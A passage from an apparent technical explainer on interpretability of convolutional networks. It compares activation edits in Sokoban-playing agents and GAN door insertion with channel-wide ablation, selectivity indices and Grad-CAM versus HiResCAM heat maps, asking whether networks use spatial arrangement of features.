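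Studies of networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban show more of the mechanism. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks have three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, which run three times before every move and carry activations to the next move. Their feature maps have one cell for each square of the board, so it is easy to choose which cell to edit.

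In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict from the network's activations what would later happen at each square. One set predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it would not. Classifiers given only the 32 values at the square itself did nearly as well as those given the surrounding 3 × 3 cells. The network's information about a square is therefore mostly in that square's own cell.

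Each classifier has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer. The researchers used these lists to edit the activations g at a chosen square (x, y):

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the list for "never" at squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. The table gives success rates in per cent for 200 levels of each kind, and the rates for random lists of similar size.

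| Layer edited | Agent's route, learned list | Agent's route, random list | Box's route, learned list | Box's route, random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random lists succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. The agent had only two routes, so any disturbance that kept it off the short one may have left it with the long one. The learned lists did much better, which shows that the content of the edit matters. Applying the same list at different squares would test whether position matters.

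### Reading arrangement from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler encoding in a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", many of which represent movement in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels represent moves in the next ten or so steps and others represent later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

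Because individual channels have these meanings, the researchers could interpret the filter weights, or kernels, that connect them. In simplified form, let R(x) be the value of a box-right channel in column x. One kernel extends a path forwards and another extends it backwards:

R(x) gains a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1), with a and b positive

Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6, so the agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first layers raise R(2) next to the box and R(5) next to the target. One application of the kernels then raises R(3) from the left and R(4) from the right, which completes the path. Other kernels connect box-right with box-down, which allows paths to turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight.

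The position of the large weight within the kernel encodes where a box will be after one push. This is relative arrangement in the sense defined at the start, because the same kernel applies everywhere on the board and relates each square to its neighbour, much like the earlier two-position filter that responded to "A, B" but not to "B, A". The weights are the same for every input, whereas an intervention tests the network on particular inputs. However, the averaged kernels simplify a network with several interacting gates, so their interpretation also needs testing.

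One test changed values at wall squares. When a path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value there, and the kernels carry that value back along the path, which weakens the path. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments in 512 levels when a planned square lost more than half its value just after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for later moves, and in 48.9 per cent in those for imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions. In one level, the edited network planned a path through the wall. The test measures the neighbouring activation, not the agent's move, but it directly shows that the value at one square affects the value at the next.

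Two changes to the weights also had the expected effects. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels left both routes active, whereas the intact network soon suppressed one. On boards larger than those in training, long paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying the kernels that update the state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15.

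The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one the network had chosen. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 moves on which this worked.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The first two scores are high partly because these channels are close to the output, so the scores are weak evidence about the stored plan. Agent paths score low because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push a box.

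The next-action channels show how a network can use arrangement and then discard it. The path channels record moves at particular squares, and the network reads out the move recorded at the agent's square. Max-pooling then copies this value across the whole board, so the direction now depends on which channel is active, not on where it is active. An image classifier could do the same before global average pooling, as described earlier.

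In an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made edits with linear classifiers instead of individual channels. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases on average, and in 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The 86.3 per cent for box-path channels also counts any alternative direction, so it should be compared with the 82.5 per cent, and the difference is small. For agent paths, the improvement from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent is clear.

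The 2024 study suggests that some edits failed because they changed only the current square, while other squares still held a plan that contradicted the edit. When the researchers stopped making an edit that led to a poor plan, the network usually returned to a better one. A similar problem arises in classifiers when cells next to the edited one still encode the original part.

The 2025 study also ablated whole channels. It set their stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board, which removed any plan carried over from earlier moves. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent for the 59 path channels and 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Ablating only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. The path channels therefore matter for solving the puzzles, but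 only the edits and the kernels show what a value at a particular square does.

Four more independently trained networks developed similar channels and kernels. The explanation doesn't account for how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Adding doors to generated churches

In an image generator, the effect of an edit is visible in the picture. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators trained on photographs of particular kinds of scenes, including churches.

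The feature map at the generator's fourth layer has 8 × 8 cells and 512 channels, and the finished image is 256 pixels wide. The researchers identified 20 channels that together cause doors to appear. They set these channels at a single cell to fixed high values, typical of places where doors occur, and ran the later layers to produce the image. The channels and values are the same at every cell, so any difference in the result between cells must come from the rest of the feature map or from the cell's position.

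In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar edit at every cell in 10,000 generated images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. They counted the new door pixels using a second network trained to label objects in photographs. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. The size, orientation and style of the new doors suited the building.

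The 2018 study traced the edit through the generator's later layers, measuring the change in each channel relative to that channel's usual activity. The effect of the same small edit grew as it passed through the network, peaking at layer 12, and by layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The difference therefore exists inside the generator, before any image is labelled. This is evidence that labelling errors are not the full explanation, although the labelling network might fail to recognise a door in the sky because it learned from ordinary scenes.

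Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, describe this as a veto by the later layers. The measurements show that these layers limit the edit's effect in the sky, but not how they do so. The layers might cancel the door signal, or they might just fail to amplify it without signs of a building. The 2018 study leaves the mechanism open.

The result also does not establish that the generator relates one cell to another. Each insertion changes 20 of the 512 values in a cell, and the other 492 may still represent a wall or the sky. A later layer might produce a door only when door values and building values occur together in the same cell, which would not require comparing cells. To test for relations between cells, an experimenter could insert the door values into a cell that represents a wall, then replace only the surrounding cells with sky. Absolute position may also contribute,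 since the sky is usually at the top of the picture, but it is less likely to explain the failures in trees, which often stand beside buildings at the same height.

The 2020 study set the 20 channels most closely matched to trees to zero at every cell, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images and left buildings largely the same. The generator therefore depends heavily on these channels to draw trees, though other channels also contribute. Because the edit was the same at every cell, it does not show whether the effect of a value in these channels depends on its position.

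Walls and windows often replaced the trees that disappeared. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed the parts of the building hidden by the trees. The later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, as they do when they fit a door to its building. Examining the building channels at those cells before the removal could distinguish these explanations.

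Edits at chosen positions also work in diffusion models, but their effect depends on when in the generation process they are made. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes a way to switch on a learned feature at any chosen position. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that such edits could confine objects to one quarter of the picture when made early. Edits to the whole picture changed its composition when made early, its style when made midway and only fine texture when made at the end. Testing only late edits can therefore miss an effect of position.

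### What carries over to image classifiers

The maze study's control is also useful for classifiers. An experimenter could take the channels that respond to wheels in one bicycle photograph and replace their activations with those from other photographs, some with the wheels in the same place and some with them elsewhere. If both kinds of replacement changed the bicycle score equally, the score would not depend on the wheels' position in those channels. The experimenter would still have to shift the whole bicycle to separate the effect of absolute position from that of relative arrangement.

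Many channels in the Sokoban network are displaced from the board by a square or two, so a high value for one square appears in a nearby cell. Taufeeque and colleagues measured these displacements by testing which shift best aligned each channel with the game. A paste test on a classifier needs a similar check, or the experimenter may unknowingly put the part in the wrong cell.

In principle, it should also be possible to read arrangement from a classifier's weights, since classifiers use the same kind of filters. A filter that combines an eye channel above with a beak channel below might detect that arrangement, and swapping the two activations would test whether it does. But this requires channels with clear meanings, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that weight-level explanations of vision models cover only a small part of one network, InceptionV1.

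Evidence that position matters in maze and Sokoban networks does not show that it matters in ImageNet classifiers. A maze network needs the cheese's position to reach it reliably, and a Sokoban network needs the positions of the boxes. An ImageNet classifier can recognise many objects from small local features, so its training may not require it to relate distant parts. Its cells are also less separate, since a late cell in ResNet-50 can depend on most of the photograph, whereas the values at one square in a Sokoban network mainly describe that square.

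Training penalises generators and classifiers for different errors. If a generator drew doors in the sky, the discriminator could learn to reject those images. An ordinary classifier's training data rarely includes such images, so nothing in particular trains it to score them lower. However, the discriminator is also a classifier, which labels images as real or generated. If the generator learned where doors belong from the discriminator's training signal, the discriminator must have responded to the doors' surroundings, but these experiments edited only the generator.

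## What ablating whole channels reports and what it misses

Researchers often remove a channel from every cell of an image classifier at once, but seldom edit single cells. They usually set the channel to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. This shows how much the network depends on a feature, but not whether the feature's position matters, because the ablation removes the feature everywhere.

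### Selective channels and overall performance

Many earlier studies had highlighted channels that respond mainly to one class, but without testing whether networks depend on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran that test. To measure how selective a channel was, they averaged it over all cells and then over the test images of each class. If μ₁ is the highest class average and μ₂ is the average over all other classes, the index is

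selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

It is 1 for a channel that responds to only one class and 0 for a channel that responds equally to all of them.

They then ablated one channel at a time and recorded the increase in the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, ablating more selective channels tended to increase the loss less (rank correlation −0.428). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a channel's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance, and suggested that highly selective channels might even harm a network.

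*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found a similar pattern when removing many channels in succession. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order in the early and middle stages of a trained network, but more damage in the last stage.

The replacement value also affected the results. On CIFAR-10, setting channels to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, even though Morcos and colleagues computed a separate mean for each cell, which kept the channel's typical layout. This is possibly because later layers often receive zeros from an inactive channel but seldom receive average values at every cell.

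### What averaging over classes concealed

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the ablations but reported the loss of accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

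The two results are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses. The losses for hostels and bedrooms total 38 points, which averages to 0.10 points over 365 classes, about half of the overall change. Removing a channel that affects only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 100 / 365 = 0.27 points, even if accuracy on that class falls from 100% to 0.

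Ablating other channels in that layer had similar effects. For more than half of the channels, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Each ablation also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which made the overall drop even smaller. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that removing a tenth or a quarter of the filters in each layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, had effects that varied by class.

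The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by luck. With 200 test images per class, a 10-point drop is only 20 images. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by ablating random directions, each a mixture of many channels. The largest drops were smaller for these directions than for real channels, so luck does not explain the result.

Selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, but not the overall drop. This reconciles the two studies for networks with hundreds of classes. This explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points. An effect that large would still be visible after averaging over classes, so the negative correlation there probably has another cause.

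Bau and colleagues, in the 2020 study that also inserted doors into generated churches, removed groups of channels from a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes. For each class, they tested how accurately the network distinguished that class from all the others, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These are the results for ski resorts, in per cent, when channels were removed from the last convolutional layer, which has 512.

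| Channels removed | Ski resort, two-way test | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the four most important channels, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski resort score to 64.0 per cent. Bau and colleagues chose the channels using training images and measured the damage on other images, so the selection does not inflate the effect. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important channels for each class lowered the average score to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

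The classifier evidently recognises ski resorts mainly from a few features such as snow and mountains. It might need the snow to be below the mountains, or it might only need both to be somewhere in the picture. The 20 remaining channels keep their full 14 × 14 maps, and VGG-16's fully connected layers could use the layout in them. An experimenter could test this by keeping only these channels and applying the same permutation to the cells of each one. If the score stayed near 77.7 per cent, the network would not need the layout of these features.

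### What adding up the cells can conceal

Zhou and colleagues found a hidden effect by looking at each class separately. The selectivity index and the ablation both combine all cells of a channel into one number, so separating the positions as well might reveal another effect.

Suppose a channel responds to blue surfaces. In mountain scenes its four cells, from top to bottom, have the values 4, 4, 0 and 0, because the sky is blue. In beach scenes they have the values 0, 0, 4 and 4, because the sky is grey and the sea is blue. The average is 2 for both classes, so the selectivity index is 0, although the top cell alone separates the classes perfectly.

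Ablating a whole channel similarly combines the effects of its cells. In the toy bicycle classifier, removing the wheel channel lowers the logit by 1.75. The bottom-left cell contributes 1 and the bottom-right 0.75, but the total doesn't show this split. In a network with separate weights for each cell, the contributions can cancel. If a wheel at the bottom raised the bicycle score by 1 and a wheel at the top lowered it by 1, removing the wheel channel from an image with both would leave the score unchanged.

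*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* provides some evidence that a channel in ResNet-50 can raise the highest logit at some cells and lower it at others. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so their sum could be much smaller than either. This relation weakened in later layers. However, the signs may depend on what the image contains at each cell rather than on the cell's position.

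### A four-cell example

A small example, which comes from none of the studies discussed here, shows what channel-wide ablation can miss. Four cells stand in a row. Part A is at cells 2 and 4, and part B is at cell 3, so the channels are

A = (0, 1, 0, 1) and B = (0, 0, 1, 0)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One network responds to an A immediately to the left of a B:

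arrangement output = Σᵢ ReLU(Aᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁ − 1), with B₅ = 0

The other adds up each channel first, so it cannot use positions:

co-occurrence output = ReLU(ΣA + ΣB − 1)

| Change | Arrangement network | Co-occurrence network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Ablate channel A everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A at cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A at cell 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Move A from cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating channel A takes both outputs to zero, which correctly shows that both networks depend on A. Ablating single cells shows that the arrangement network depends on the A at cell 2 but not on the one at cell 4, while the co-occurrence network's output falls by the same amount whichever A is ablated. Moving the A at cell 2 one cell to the left shows the difference most clearly. The image still contains two As and one B, so the co-occurrence output stays at 2, but no A is directly to the left of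 the B, so the arrangement output falls to 0.

Ablating channel B makes the arrangement network output 0, while the co-occurrence network still outputs 1 because the image has two As. This difference is not evidence of arrangement, because a co-occurrence network that outputs the smaller of the two totals would match the arrangement network, giving 1 for the intact image and 0 after ablating either channel. However many channels a network has, some function of their totals will reproduce all its channel-wide ablation results on a given image, because each ablation leaves a different set of totals and the function can assign any output to each set. Channel-wide ablation on one image therefore cannot prove that a network uses arrangement.

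Single-cell ablation also fails to distinguish the two networks if there is no spare A. With A only at cell 2 and B at cell 3, both networks output 1, and ablating either part changes both outputs to 0. Moving A to cell 1 still distinguishes them, with outputs of 0 and 1. A photograph with a single beak or saddle is like this case, so ablating the part, in one cell or in all of them, shows only that the network depends on it.

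As in the paste test, the output could also fall after moving A alone because the network depends on A's absolute position. Moving A and B together one cell to the left rules this out, because the arrangement network's output stays at 1.

### Heat maps that average over cells

Heat maps of a classifier's evidence can lose position in the same way, even though their purpose is to show places. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation, which is the rate at which the score changes as the activation increases. It averages the gradients over all cells to give each channel a single weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that this averaging can highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, keeps a separate gradient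 for each cell. If h_c(p) is the activation of channel c at cell p, g_c(p) its gradient and ḡ_c the average of that gradient over all cells, then

Grad-CAM(p) = Σ_c ḡ_c · h_c(p)

HiResCAM(p) = Σ_c g_c(p) · h_c(p)

In the four-cell arrangement network, the gradient is 1 for A at cell 2 and for B at cell 3, and 0 everywhere else. (At cell 4 the ReLU's input is exactly 0, where software normally sets the gradient to 0.) In the four-cell co-occurrence network, the gradient is 1 for both channels at every cell.

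| Heat map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement network, Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arrangement network, HiResCAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Co-occurrence network, either method | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually rescale these maps to run from 0 to 1. After rescaling, Grad-CAM gives the same map for both networks and wrongly highlights the spare A in the arrangement network, whereas HiResCAM does not highlight it.

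Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single linear layer follows the last feature map. For two such networks, they measured how far the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps were from the true contributions of the cells. Across 20 kinds of object, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, while HiResCAM's was always 0, as the proof guarantees. In chest scans, some Grad-CAM maps for lung abnormalities highlighted the heart or the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps for the same predictions highlighted the lungs.

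Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped slightly better with the labelled objects (31.8 against 29.1 per cent for one of the networks). They tend to spread over more of the object than the network used, so a map can cover the object neatly without accurately showing what the classifier relied on.

For networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer, such as a standard ResNet-50, the two methods give identical maps at the last feature map. Pooling gives every cell the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Draelos and Carin had to use modified networks without this pooling to compare the methods.

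HiResCAM shows where the evidence was, but not whether it had to be in that position. If the spare A is missing, HiResCAM highlights cells 2 and 3 in both four-cell networks, and we can distinguish the networks only by moving a part.

### Channels that encode position

Ablating a whole channel can provide evidence about position if the channel's activity depends on where things are. Islam and colleagues had shown that a network can encode position in its pooled channels. They looked for such channels in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They gave it each image and its mirror image, averaged each channel over all cells, and ranked the channels by how much the two averages differed. They then removed channels from a 2,048-channel layer. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true regions, in per cent.

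| Channels removed | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

The researchers also ranked channels by whether they responded more strongly to scenes with pedestrians on the left or on the right. Removing the top ten "left" channels lowered the score for the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing the top ten "right" channels lowered it by 0.08 points. The researchers removed each channel at every position but measured the damage by region, much as Zhou and colleagues measured it by class.

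Mirroring an image changes the direction objects face as well as their position, so a channel that responds to left-facing cars anywhere in the picture would still rank highly. Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking using a network with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern. This check cannot rule out that the channels respond to direction rather than position, because mirroring every filter changes a channel's average in almost exactly the same way as mirroring the image. The regional result is stronger evidence, though cars on the two sides of a road also tend to appear at different angles.

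Even if these channels encode position, they encode absolute position. Islam and colleagues explicitly leave aside the positions of features relative to one another.

### The case for channel-wide tests

Ablating whole channels takes far fewer runs than testing single activations. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels with 196 cells each, so ablating every channel in turn takes 512 runs per image, and ablating every activation takes 100,352. Moving every activation to each of the other 195 cells in its channel would take nearly 20 million runs.

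There would also be too many results for a person to read. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes summaries by channel and by position as "extremely lossy", but notes that tens of thousands of separate activations are too much information. It suggests grouping activations that work together across channels and positions. These groups describe only one image, so each new image needs its own.

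A channel applies the same filter to every image, whereas a given cell may cover an ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so an experimenter can ablate a channel across a whole dataset. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, ranked channels by how strongly they were associated with that region, and ablated them in other photographs of Birmans. The ranking from one image predicted which channels mattered in the others. The experiment used the tail region to choose the channels but ablated them at every position, so it does not show that the tail's position mattered.

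Removing a channel everywhere also avoids some problems of editing single cells. It leaves no copy of the feature in the same channel at neighbouring cells, and the zeros do not form a false border in the middle of the map.

Channel-wide ablation is therefore a good way to choose features for more detailed tests. For the 20 channels most important to a class, moving each channel's strongest activation to every other cell would require 20 × 195 = 3,900 runs per image. The maze researchers likewise identified 11 cheese-tracking channels before editing single activations.

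Such a search would overlook channels whose effects cancel across cells and channels that duplicate one another. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that if several channels carry the same feature, removing any one of them may have little effect even though the network needs the feature. Removing channels in groups partly solves this problem. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever channel hurt a class most, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 per cent on average after five removals and by more than 40 per cent after ten. Removing random groups had almost no effect.

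Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating channels. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when they reduced it by a factor of about 20. High accuracy evidently did not require channels with a high selectivity index. But the index again averages each channel over its cells, so a network could in principle avoid the penalty with channels that respond equally strongly to different classes but in different places.

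No published study appears to have ablated both whole channels and single cells in the same image classifier. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* ablates only whole channels. For example, removing 2 per cent of a layer's channels, chosen for their contribution to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but barely affected the others.

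The bed channel that Zhou and colleagues found would be a good place to start. AlexNet has several fully connected layers after its last feature map, so the position of a bed could affect its answer. On photographs of bedrooms, an experimenter could ablate the channel everywhere, then only at the cells that cover the bed. In a third test, the experimenter could move the values from those cells to the ceiling without changing their total. If the bedroom score fell after both ablations but not after the move, it would depend on the bed being present but not on its being in the usual place.
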